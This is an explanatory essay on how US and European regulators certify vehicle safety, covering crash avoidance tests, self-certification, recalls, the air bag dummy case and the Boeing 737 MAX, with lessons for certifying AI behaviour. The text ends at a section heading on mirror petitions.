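# Certifying AI behaviour: results, designs or development processes, with evidence from car safety regulation

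## What changes when safety rules aim to prevent harm instead of limiting it?

In the United States, safety rules for the construction and performance of motor vehicles long dealt mainly with limiting injury in collisions, through equipment such as seat belts, air bags and padded dashboards. Since the 2000s, regulators have added rules for equipment that prevents collisions. Companies now also carry passengers in several American cities in cars that need no human driver. Software decides when these cars brake, so regulators have to judge how a machine behaves to determine whether the cars are safe. Governments face a related problem with general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

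Harm mitigation means reducing the damage once something has gone wrong, as a seat belt does in a crash, while harm avoidance means preventing the harmful event, as automatic braking does. A car can do well on one and badly on the other.

Buyers can hardly check either for themselves, so someone else has to vouch for the car. Certification is a formal statement, by a maker, a third party or a government, that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. Under type approval, the European practice, a government authority approves a model before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and the regulator checks after sale. The United States relies on self-certification, as James Owens explained when he was deputy administrator of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Makers must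 certify that their products meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

### Results, designs and processes

A certificate can cover the results a product achieves, its design, or the process an organisation uses to build and run it.

A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a defined test and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. The US rule on automatic braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is largely a performance standard. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h must stop without touching it, and the maker may use radar, cameras or anything else that works. Results in a staged test differ from a track record, which is harm measured in actual use, such as injuries per million miles.

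A design rule, or equipment mandate, requires a particular device or arrangement, such as a mirror. For example, NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) requires a car to have a system that can brake each of its four wheels separately.

A process rule governs how an organisation designs, checks and runs its product. Scholars call this management-based regulation. For example, the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that companies putting automated vehicles on the road follow formal protocols, modelled on aviation, so that everyone in the field learns from each safety incident. Makers can also combine evidence about results, designs and processes in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

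Results, designs and development processes each have drawbacks as a basis for certification. A test result holds for the conditions of the test. A required device is easy to check for, but the requirement can remain after the technology is outdated. Good procedures can still produce a bad product. These drawbacks were tolerable for most crash protection, and the history of the standards helps explain why.

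### From correcting drivers to redesigning cars

Early American policy also tried to prevent crashes, but it focused on drivers, through traffic law, licensing and appeals to take care. In *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Kevin Frazier writes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit founded in the late 1950s, helped shift the discussion from avoiding crashes to surviving them. Much of the responsibility shifted too, from drivers to carmakers. Frazier is arguing for a similar institute for new technologies and may give the IIHS too much credit, but what Congress did next clearly shows the change of direction.

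The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 empowered the federal government to set vehicle standards, provided they were practicable, met a safety need and were stated in objective terms. Fifty years later, Daniel Malone, a product-safety lawyer, and John Creamer, an adviser on car regulation, wrote in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Automated Driving Meets Regulation NHTSA and the Next 50 Years* that car buyers of the time generally refused to pay extra for seat belts and interior padding, so Congress required manufacturers to fit them. They also attribute the federal standards to the lack of any technology in the 1960s and 1970s that could prevent an accident.

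That last claim is a little too strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sorts the federal standards into crash avoidance, crashworthiness and post-crash survivability. The devices it lists include brake hoses and rearview mirrors as well as belts and air bags. But brake hoses and mirrors only help a driver who is already trying to avoid the crash, and no equipment existed that would act when the driver failed to.

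The programme coincided with a fall in deaths from 4.74 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 to 1.1 in 2019, according to Owens, who credits changes in social norms and driving laws as well as better vehicles. The Congressional Research Service reports NHTSA's own estimate that its standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

Better protection for car occupants does much less for pedestrians, and seat belts don't help them at all. Pedestrian deaths in US traffic rose from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and an early estimate for 2022 was 7,345. The largest gains for pedestrians have to come from cars not hitting them, or hitting them more slowly.

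### Stability control

Electronic stability control brought prevention into ordinary American cars on a large scale. Sensors track the driver's steering and the car's yaw rate (how fast it rotates about a vertical axis). If the tail starts to swing out (oversteer) or the front runs wide in a bend (understeer), a computer brakes individual wheels to turn the car back towards its intended path, and cuts engine power if necessary. The driver still steers, but the system may correct a loss of control before the driver notices it.

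NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (April 2007) made electronic stability control compulsory in vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. The rule took effect in stages from September 2008 and covered all but a few new light vehicles by September 2011. Manufacturers were already adopting the system, which was in 29 percent of 2006 models, and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it, but attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the rule itself.

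The test is a violent swerve. A machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, holds it there briefly and straightens it. Write *r*(*t*) for the yaw rate *t* seconds after the steering input ends, and *r*ₚ for the highest yaw rate after the wheel changed direction. The car passes on stability if

*r*(1.00) ≤ 0.35 *r*ₚ and *r*(1.75) ≤ 0.20 *r*ₚ.

Both limits require the car to stop rotating soon after the driver straightens the wheel. A car that barely responded to steering could meet them, so the standard also sets a minimum response. In the sharper swerves, a vehicle of up to 3,500 kg must move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering.

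This swerve tests for oversteer. NHTSA had no test for understeer, and it explained why in a footnote to the 2007 rule. The agency found it "almost impossible to devise a single performance test" that a maker could pass only by using stability control. Nobody had developed a practical, repeatable understeer test, and the agency thought one would take several more years of research. It could delay the whole rule, leave out understeer for the time being, or write understeer control into the definition of the required equipment. It chose the definition because waiting would lead to more deaths. A maker must therefore supply, on request, diagrams of the hardware and the control logic, and an account of how the computer limits understeer. Understeer control is half of what the device does, and for that half the certificate covers a design and some documents but no measured result.

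The consumer group Public Citizen complained in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* that the rule required understeer control without a performance test for it, and that every system then on the road did more than the new minimum. NHTSA defended the rule on the grounds that all existing systems had the necessary parts and that makers were highly unlikely to weaken them merely because there was no test. That prediction is reasonable for a mature product whose makers have already paid for the hardware, but it would be much weaker for a new product that its makers are still redesigning.

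The device worked on the road. In 2007, NHTSA estimated from crash data that it would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles. A 2011 study by the agency, cited in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, found fatal single-vehicle crashes down by 55 percent for cars and 50 percent for light trucks and vans. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the later ones count only fatal crashes and group the vehicles differently, but the effect is large in both.

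### Automatic emergency braking

Unlike stability control, which helps a driver who is steering, automatic emergency braking can act even when the driver does nothing. When sensors detect an imminent collision, the car warns the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver brakes too weakly or not at all.

Here too, carmakers acted before the law required it. In March 2016, 20 makers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to fit low-speed automatic braking to nearly all new cars by September 2022, and about 90 percent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of automatic braking. NHTSA issued a binding standard in May 2024 because the promise covered speeds only up to about 40 km/h, and the great majority of deaths and injuries occur above that. It forecast that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost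 of about $354 million, mostly for software. For systems already on the road, the agency cites IIHS estimates of 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes and 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But Its Not Strong Enough Advocates Warn* (2023) noted that European law had made emergency braking standard in 2022, together with lane-keeping, drowsiness detection and speed warnings.

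The American standard requires the braking to operate at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian, but its tests are narrower. The no-contact tests in the eCFR text cover the following situations.

| Situation on the track | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | The other party | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80; 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Does not move | Day |
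| Slower car ahead | 40–80; 70–100 if the driver also brakes | 20 km/h | Day |
| Car ahead brakes | 50 or 80 | Starts at the same speed, 12–40 m ahead, then slows at 0.3–0.5 g | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Does not move | Day and dark |
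| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

When the car ahead is stationary or slower, the test run starts at a distance of *L* = 5.0 × (*v*₁ − *v*₂), or five seconds at the closing speed, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the tested car and the car ahead in metres per second. At 80 km/h towards a stationary car, this is about 111 metres. Any contact is a failure, so a car that slows from 80 km/h to 5 km/h before touching the target gets the same result as one that never brakes, even though the standard's stated purpose includes making crashes less severe.

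A system that brakes unnecessarily could still pass all of these tests, so two more check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the type road crews lay across trenches in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system may not add braking of 0.25 g or more to what the driver applies in either test. NHTSA considered whether a maker could instead submit documents showing that it had followed a process standard, but kept the track tests.

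The current regulation requires most carmakers to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. NHTSA has proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032, with 60 days for comment, although the headline of its 24 November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the extension is settled. The current dates remain in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that a legal challenge to the standard is on hold in a federal appeals court.

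NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two and a half years earlier, the agency had judged the same technology mature enough to mandate, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the target in its tests. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group said the delay was hard to reconcile with the same department's efforts to speed up driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. That objection is reasonable, but a driverless car with an expensive array of sensors may brake better than a family saloon with one camera and one radar.

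### Why a prevented crash is harder to certify

A frontal crash test fixes the speed, the dummies in the seats and a barrier that does not react to the car. Engineers can repeat the test, change one part and compare the results. Most of what led up to a crash no longer matters by the moment of impact. The belt loads the driver's chest in the same way whether the driver was drunk, dazzled or reading a message. A few such tests can therefore represent a great many real collisions fairly well.

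Crash tests predict how well a car will protect people fairly well, but not perfectly, because occupants vary more than test barriers do. Owens recalls that NHTSA required air bags before it knew enough about the early designs, and that the bags killed or seriously injured many people, women in particular, who sat too close to the steering wheel. Crash protection has therefore surprised regulators too, but the surprise came from a few differences between occupants, such as size, posture and position, and regulators can add dummies to a test to cover these.

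Crash avoidance cannot be tested with a similarly short list of conditions. Whether a car brakes in time depends on the light, the road surface, the weather, the pedestrian's clothes, parked vehicles and much else. If only ten factors mattered and each could take five values, there would be 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, which is too many to run on a test track. NHTSA faced this problem in 2007 with understeer, which is much simpler. It warned that even if someone invented a test, a standard that did not require specific equipment on the car might still be impracticable because of the number of test conditions.

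American law, however, requires a standard to be objective. Owens explains that anyone with the resources must be able to repeat the test and get the same result. To keep conditions constant, the braking tests take place on dry, smooth, almost level pavement, between 0 and 40 °C, with no rain or fog, no low sun ahead and no bridge overhead. The tests with a car in front take place by day, although 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in the dark. No test involves a cyclist, an omission that the League of American Bicyclists had already criticised in the proposed rule. These gaps reflect a trade-off, because each extra condition makes a test more like real driving but harder to repeat.

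ITF warns that makers will overfit to scenarios they know in advance, so that the car becomes good at the test without becoming equally good at driving. It asks authorities to keep changing and randomising the scenarios. NHTSA reduced this problem by letting the tester pick any speed within a range, so a maker cannot tune the car to a single speed, but the kinds of situation tested are still public and fixed.

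Preventing a crash also depends on how other people behave, which the tests simplify. The mannequin crosses the track in a straight line at a steady 5 or 8 km/h and does not react to the car, whereas a real pedestrian may see the car and stop, step back or run. Where the procedure calls for manual braking, a controller replaces the driver and presses the pedal 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning. Automatic braking can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and NHTSA is now asking for data on the risks of unexpected braking. Designers can nearly always reduce missed braking by accepting more false braking. Only two tests check for false braking, one with a steel plate and one with a pair of parked cars, so they cover few of the situations in which it could occur.

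Suppose that the car passes and goes on sale. Finding out whether it prevents crashes is awkward as well, because a prevented crash leaves no wreck, no police report and usually no memory. When a belt saves somebody there is at least a collision to examine, and a laboratory can stage it again without the belt. The effect of an avoidance system shows only as a difference between rates:

effectiveness = 1 − (crash rate with the system ÷ crash rate without it).

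A value of 50 percent means that 50 of every 100 expected crashes did not occur, though nobody can identify which ones. Calculating it requires data from many cars over many miles, and a comparison group that drives in similar places and in a similar way. For stability control, those data came from vehicles that makers had equipped voluntarily, years before the rule took full effect. A regulator has no comparable data when deciding on a new system.

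The devices discussed so far assist a human driver. Removing that driver changes the purpose of a vehicle standard. For conventional cars, NHTSA oversees the vehicle, while the states license drivers and police their driving. A brake standard establishes that a car can stop within a set distance once someone applies the brakes. It does not cover whether the driver applies them in time, which is a matter for state licensing.

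An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The conditions in which it is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds, are its operational design domain. The manufacturer of such a car supplies the system that controls when to brake as well as the brakes themselves. NHTSA's 2026 proposal on brakes for driverless cars shows the limits of the old type of rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* that the proposal would drop the required manual brake control and leave the stopping distances unchanged. That is sensible, but a short stopping distance doesn't show that the software will detect a child.

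Regulators have begun to plan tests of automated driving software's behavioural competencies, which are driving skills that a tester can check, such as stopping for a school bus. A short driving test works for humans because the examiner already knows a good deal about people. A candidate who stops for one school bus will very probably stop for the next, in a different town and in the rain. ITF points out that automated systems reach decisions in fundamentally different ways from humans, and concludes that separate rules for drivers and for vehicles do not fit them. The examiner's knowledge of people therefore does not carry over, and a pass is weaker evidence that the software will stop for the next bus. The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that the more automated systems, from those that steer and brake under a driver's supervision up to driverless taxis, still had no standard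 method of safety evaluation.

### Keeping both kinds of protection

Preventing crashes is still worthwhile, but a car's certified ability to avoid them should not substitute for its ability to protect people when it fails. Road-safety specialists call the underlying idea the Safe System approach. It assumes that mistakes and unexpected behaviour are unavoidable, and requires that they do not lead to death or serious injury. Vehicles, roads and speeds should all leave room for error. The ITF holds that this applies equally to human drivers and to AI, and recommends it as the basis for regulating automated vehicles. Malone and Creamer expected automation to prevent millions of accidents, but still thought it virtually certain that the systems would at some point meet complex conditions and fail.

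Simple arithmetic favours keeping both. Expected deaths are the product of three numbers:

deaths = miles driven × crashes per mile × deaths per crash.

Prevention lowers the crash rate, and crash protection lowers the number of deaths per crash. Halving both cuts deaths to a quarter. But if a carmaker halves the crash rate and then removes enough protection to double the deaths per crash, total deaths do not fall. Prevention and protection also rest on different evidence. The case for a seat belt does not depend on a forecast of what software will do at an unfamiliar junction, so an error in that forecast does not reduce the belt's benefit.

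Multiplying the two effects somewhat overstates their combined benefit, because they are not independent. Braking systems work less well at high speed, and high-speed crashes are also the ones that belts and air bags are least able to make survivable. The crashes that braking systems fail to prevent may therefore be worse, on average, than today's crashes. Pedestrians have no belt or air bag, so when a car does hit them, their protection comes mostly from a lower impact speed. The braking standard gives no credit for that reduction, because a car passes only if it avoids contact.

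## How does self-certification work, and what keeps it honest?

In the United States, carmakers declare that their own new models meet safety standards, and NHTSA tests some of the cars after they go on sale. No official approves a model beforehand. The system depends on makers expecting a false declaration to cost them more than it saves, so the chance of being caught and the resulting losses matter as much as the standards.

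### From standard to recall

The procedure is in chapter 301 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which now contains the 1966 Act. The Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, first issues safety standards under section 30111 (*Standards*). Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. It normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after it is issued, though the Secretary may set another date for good cause. More than 60 standards were in force in 2020, according to a notice on NHTSA's test procedures (NHTSA, 2020).

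Section 30115 of the U.S. Code, *Certification of compliance*, then requires the maker to certify to the dealer on delivery that the car complies with every applicable standard, and to fix a permanent label to the car. The maker may not certify the car if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Section 30112 bans the sale of a new car that fails a standard or has no certificate.

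A maker can exercise reasonable care without running the federal tests. It may rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead, as NHTSA explains in the notice, and the agency may expect less of a small firm than of a large one. The test procedures in a standard describe how NHTSA itself will check compliance, so a maker that certifies a car based on a computer model risks the real car failing NHTSA's test.

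To check compliance, NHTSA typically buys new cars that makers have already certified and tests them. Congress requires it to keep a five-year plan that sets testing priorities. NHTSA can learn a lot about most equipment from a small sample, because cars of one model leave the factory nearly identical. If a seat belt anchorage tears out of one car, it will probably tear out of the others.

Section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, covers cars that break a safety standard or have a safety defect. When NHTSA initially decides that a car has either problem, it tells the maker and publishes the decision. The maker and anyone else with an interest can then argue against it. If the agency still finds a problem, it orders the maker to notify owners and fix it. Even without an order, a maker that decides in good faith that its car has either problem must notify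 NHTSA, the dealers and the owners.

Section 30119 of the U.S. Code lists what the notice must contain, including an assessment of the risk. Under section 30120, the maker chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The owner pays nothing unless the car was first sold more than 15 years earlier. Dealers may not sell an affected new car until the fault is fixed. NHTSA can excuse a maker from a recall if the fault has no real consequence for safety.

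The duty to recall does not depend on blame. A maker that took reasonable care and had no reason to know of a failure has a defence against the ban on selling the car, but it must still pay for the repair. This gives careful firms a reason to keep testing after they have done enough to satisfy the law.

Manufacturers can also face civil penalties. Section 30165 sets a maximum of $21,000 for each vehicle and $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation. At the maximum rate per vehicle, the fine reaches the cap at 5,000 cars, a small production run.

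A rough calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose that a maker saves *s* dollars per car by cutting a corner on *N* cars. If NHTSA finds out, with probability *p*, the maker pays *r* dollars per car for a recall and a fine *F*. On money alone, cheating pays when

*sN* > *p*(*rN* + *F*).

In an invented example, cheating saves a carmaker $50 a car, but getting caught means a recall costing $200 a car plus the maximum fine. A maker of 200,000 cars gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below about 7 percent. For two million cars, the threshold rises to about 20 percent, because the saving is ten times larger and the maximum fine is the same. The fine therefore deters large makers less than small ones, and deterring large makers depends more on the cost of the recall.

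The calculation leaves out reputational damage and lawsuits. Under Section 30103 of the statute, reprinted in NHTSA's compilation *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. An injured driver can therefore sue even if the car passed every test.

### The crash-test dummy case

A maker can certify honestly only if it can predict the result of NHTSA's test. This is the practical reason standards must use objective terms. A dispute over air bags settled what "objective terms" means.

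In 1971, NHTSA issued a version of Standard 208 that would have required every car built from August 1975 to protect people in all seats without them having to fasten anything. The agency did this mainly because few people wore belts. About 20 to 30 percent used a lap belt, and 1 to 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt. The carmakers said only air bags could meet the requirement. Compliance depended largely on readings from instruments inside a dummy during crash tests, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles (48 km) an hour.

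Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. In *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al* (1972), the Sixth Circuit ruled against them on the first two requirements of the statute. The manufacturers argued that a standard is practicable only if the necessary devices have already been developed. The court disagreed, because Congress had wanted the government to push the industry to develop new technology, and a rule limited to existing devices would let manufacturers set the pace of development. NHTSA may not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it can require manufacturers to spend more on safety research than they would choose.

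On the safety need, the makers argued that belts protect people better than air bags. The judges found that each did better in some kinds of crash. Belts were better in rollovers, for example, while air bags spread the force over more of the body and protected people who would never buckle up. The judges left the choice to the agency.

The makers won on objectivity. The court held that a test must give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated, that a rational procedure must be able to show compliance decisively, and that the result must come from measuring instruments, not opinion. The dummy failed this definition because its specification allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The chest and head could also vary, so two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash the same model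 of car and get different results.

NHTSA had more or less admitted this, calling the specification the best available. The engineering subcommittee responsible for it thought it should serve only as a guide. The agency promised to issue a better specification later and, in the meantime, to disregard a failed government test if it concluded that differences between dummies explained the result. The Sixth Circuit called the second promise illusory, because it left the maker dependent on up to three subjective judgements by officials. NHTSA could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but not the instrument for measuring it as well. The court struck out the dummy specification and ordered the agency to delay the air bag requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better one. Rhule, writing on crash-test dummies, records that NHTSA then drew up new specifications and in 1973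 created a separate part of the federal regulations to hold them.

Judge William Miller dissented, arguing that "objective" should simply mean measurable and that the agency could set the injury limits first and perfect the dummy afterwards. He pointed out that the majority's definition would rule out even a simple visual check of whether a dummy's arm had left the car during a rollover. He also warned that the decision would indefinitely postpone air bags, which promised to save lives. Air bags became compulsory in all new American cars only in the late 1990s, although later political reversals contributed far more to that delay than problems with the dummy did. Miller's definition is the more natural reading of the word, but the majority understood self-certification better, because a firm that faces penalties for a wrong prediction needs a test it can reproduce.

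The decision still limits what NHTSA can require of self-driving cars. Under the 1972 definition, a federal standard has to define good driving in quantities that an instrument can record, such as distance, speed or contact. The automatic braking tests, for example, depend on whether the car touches the target. A driving examiner may fail a learner for hesitating too long at a junction or following a cyclist too closely, but much of that is judgement, and a federal standard cannot rest on an examiner's impression.

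Repeatability is the other difficulty. Small differences in light or timing can change what driving software does in a close call, so its performance in a given test is better described as a probability than as a pass or fail. Suppose a car avoids the target in 99 percent of runs, and a standard requires 20 clean runs in a row. The chance of passing is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The maker could pass the car in good faith and NHTSA could fail an identical one the following week, much like the problem with the dummy. Allowing a few failures over a much larger number of runs would make disagreement rarer but would not eliminate it, and a requirement of identical results may not allow for a pass rate.

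The court's ruling on practicability therefore helps NHTSA less than it seems to. The agency may require better driving than any existing system can manage, but it must first provide a repeatable way to measure driving skill, which is harder than setting the requirement.

### Where the certificate stops

Most driverless taxis in the United States still have a steering wheel and pedals, according to the Congressional Research Service, and so conform to the existing standards. Each carries the same label as any other car, which covers such things as the brakes, the belts and the steering column. No federal standard covers whether the software correctly yields at a junction or interprets a police officer's hand signals, so the maker doesn't certify those abilities. NHTSA asked for comments in 2020 on a framework for defining and assessing the safety of automated driving, and in July 2026 it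 was still analysing them. Companies can voluntarily publish their own safety assessments, but only 35 have done so since 2017.

NHTSA's remaining power, over defects, is broad. Under the statute, defects include defects in performance, and motor vehicle safety includes protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A car that drives dangerously fits that description even if it breaks no standard. NHTSA has already used this power against automated vehicles for software errors, braking problems and operation outside their intended conditions.

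To show a defect in how a car drives, NHTSA has to establish that a risk is unreasonable, usually from crashes and complaints that have already occurred. It has no agreed measure of how well the car should have driven, whereas in a compliance test it runs the prescribed procedure and reads the instruments. Defect investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. The maker has also made no earlier declaration about its software's driving that NHTSA could show to be false. NHTSA can use its defect power to remove a bad system from the road, but that power does not require anyone to show beforehand that the system is good.

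State governments fill part of the gap. Federal law bars a state from setting a different standard only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance. By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, with varying rules on permits, testing and backup drivers. A company may therefore need permission to operate in one state but not in another, and these laws do not provide a national assessment of driving skill.

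A standard can also apply to a car that NHTSA has no way to test. The stability control test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel, and some companies want to build cars without steering wheels. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA said that a manufacturer could not validly certify such a car if the government had no way to verify that it complied. Some manufacturers went on certifying vehicles that NHTSA could not test exactly as prescribed, while others felt unable to. In December 2020, NHTSA reversed its position and read the statute as allowing a manufacturer that acts in good faith and with reasonable care to certify a car that the agency cannot test by its own procedure.

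The later reading fits the text of the law better, since section 30115 refers to the maker's care and not to the government's ability to test. It also means makers don't have to fit a steering wheel just so that a testing machine can use it, or ask for an exemption. But it weakens the main check on false certificates. The agency would have to judge the maker's simulations and reasoning, which is close to what the Sixth Circuit wanted to keep out of compliance decisions.

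### Approval before sale

In Europe, an authority must approve a new car model before it goes on sale. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, the carmaker submits the model to the approval authority of a member state. A testing body designated by the authority, called a technical service, carries out or witnesses the tests. If the model passes, the authority issues an approval valid throughout the European Union. The carmaker then supplies a certificate with each car declaring that it matches the approved type, so the European system also includes some self-certification.

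It also relies on checks after sale. The regulation requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and lets the European Commission fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Lawmakers added these measures after Volkswagen's diesel cars won approval using software that recognised the emissions test. Another weakness is that makers can choose which country to apply to, and they pay for the testing, which gives authorities and technical services a reason to be lenient.

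In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. It has never had enough specialists to examine everything itself, and Congress allows it to delegate. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer's employees review and approve much of the firm's work on the FAA's behalf, while the firm still pays their salaries.

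The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

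One of several official inquiries into the software's approval was the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents Boeing submitted. Information about MCAS was scattered across those documents, and the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently. The panel also found that too few FAA specialists were overseeing the work, and it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the agency.

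The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents had reported undue pressure.

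The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, together with grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions at Boeing's urging, so delegation was not the only fault. The aircraft had been found to comply with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. In December 2020, Congress tightened the system by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and to validate a maker's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical new design features.

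The 737 MAX was formally a case of prior approval, although it is sometimes used as an argument against self-certification. Boeing did much of the checking itself, but the government issued the certificate, and airlines and foreign regulators relied on it as an independent verdict. In that respect, delegated approval can be more misleading than open self-certification, where everybody knows that the manufacturer is vouching for its own product. One aircraft does not show that approval fails, since the same system, with delegation, has overseen decades in which fatal accidents on large airliners became very rare.

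### Choosing between them

Self-certification lets a maker sell an improvement as soon as it is satisfied with it, without waiting for an official to understand it. Carmakers did not need permission to fit stability control before the rule required it. The regulator can also be smaller, because it samples finished cars instead of examining every design. Responsibility is clear too, because a maker that signed the certificate itself cannot tell a court that the government approved the car.

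Supporters of prior approval reply that checking products only after sale leaves the public to discover the faults. This matters more for driving software than for most equipment, because a software flaw is present in every copy on the road and can cause a crash. A weak belt anchorage does harm only in the few cars that crash. Recalls come late and do not reach every car, which is why Congress makes NHTSA publish the percentage of recalled cars that makers have repaired. Prior approval also requires a maker to produce its evidence when it has a strong reason to cooperate, because it cannot sell anything until the authority is satisfied.

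Another advantage of approval is that it leaves more room for judgement. American makers certify first and face penalties later, so they need tests whose results they can predict, and that keeps judgement out of the standards. An approval authority can read a design file, question the engineers and ask for another test, and the maker learns the answer before it sells any cars. This flexibility is valuable because driving skill is hard to reduce to instrument readings, but only if the authority has enough people who understand the software and are free to refuse approval, which the FAA did not have for the 737 MAX.

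No study appears to have isolated the effect of either system on safety. Comparing American and European death rates would not isolate it, because the two regions also differ in technical standards, roads, speeds, vehicle sizes and drinking habits. South Korea's move from type approval to self-certification in 2003 allows a before-and-after comparison, but its cars, roads and traffic enforcement were changing at the same time. A convincing study would need similar vehicles under the same technical rules, some approved in advance and others certified by their makers, and regulators have had little reason to set one up.

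## What happens when technology overtakes a required device?

A safety standard that names a device can stay in force after the device goes out of date. Rear-view mirrors are the clearest American case. Federal standards have required them since 1968, according to *A mirrorless future?* (2019), an article from SAE, a society of automotive engineers. Mirrors are still required, even though cameras can now show a driver the same stretch of road and nobody in a driverless taxi needs to look in a mirror.

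### What the mirror standard requires

FMVSS 111 aims to reduce deaths and injuries caused by drivers not having a clear view behind them. Part of it sets a result by specifying what the mirrors must show. The outside mirror on the driver's side must show a strip of level road extending 2.4 metres out from the side of the car, from 10.7 metres behind the driver's eyes to the horizon. The inside mirror must cover a horizontal angle of at least 20 degrees and show the road starting no more than 61 metres behind the car. If it cannot, for example because a van has no rear window, the vehicle also needs a mirror on the passenger's side.

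The rest of the requirement specifies the device. The driver's outside mirror must have unit magnification, which in practice means flat glass that makes things look no smaller than they do to the naked eye. A camera and screen could show the same strip of road, but the maker could not certify the car because the rule requires a mirror. Makers may add cameras only if they keep the mirrors. Honda has done this since 2013 with a camera that shows the lane to the right when the driver signals.

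Cadillac partly avoided the mirror requirement in 2016, when NHTSA allowed it to sell a car whose inside mirror doubles as a camera screen. The screen replaced the full view from the inside mirror, which the standard does not strictly require of a car with compliant mirrors on both sides.

### The petitions for cameras

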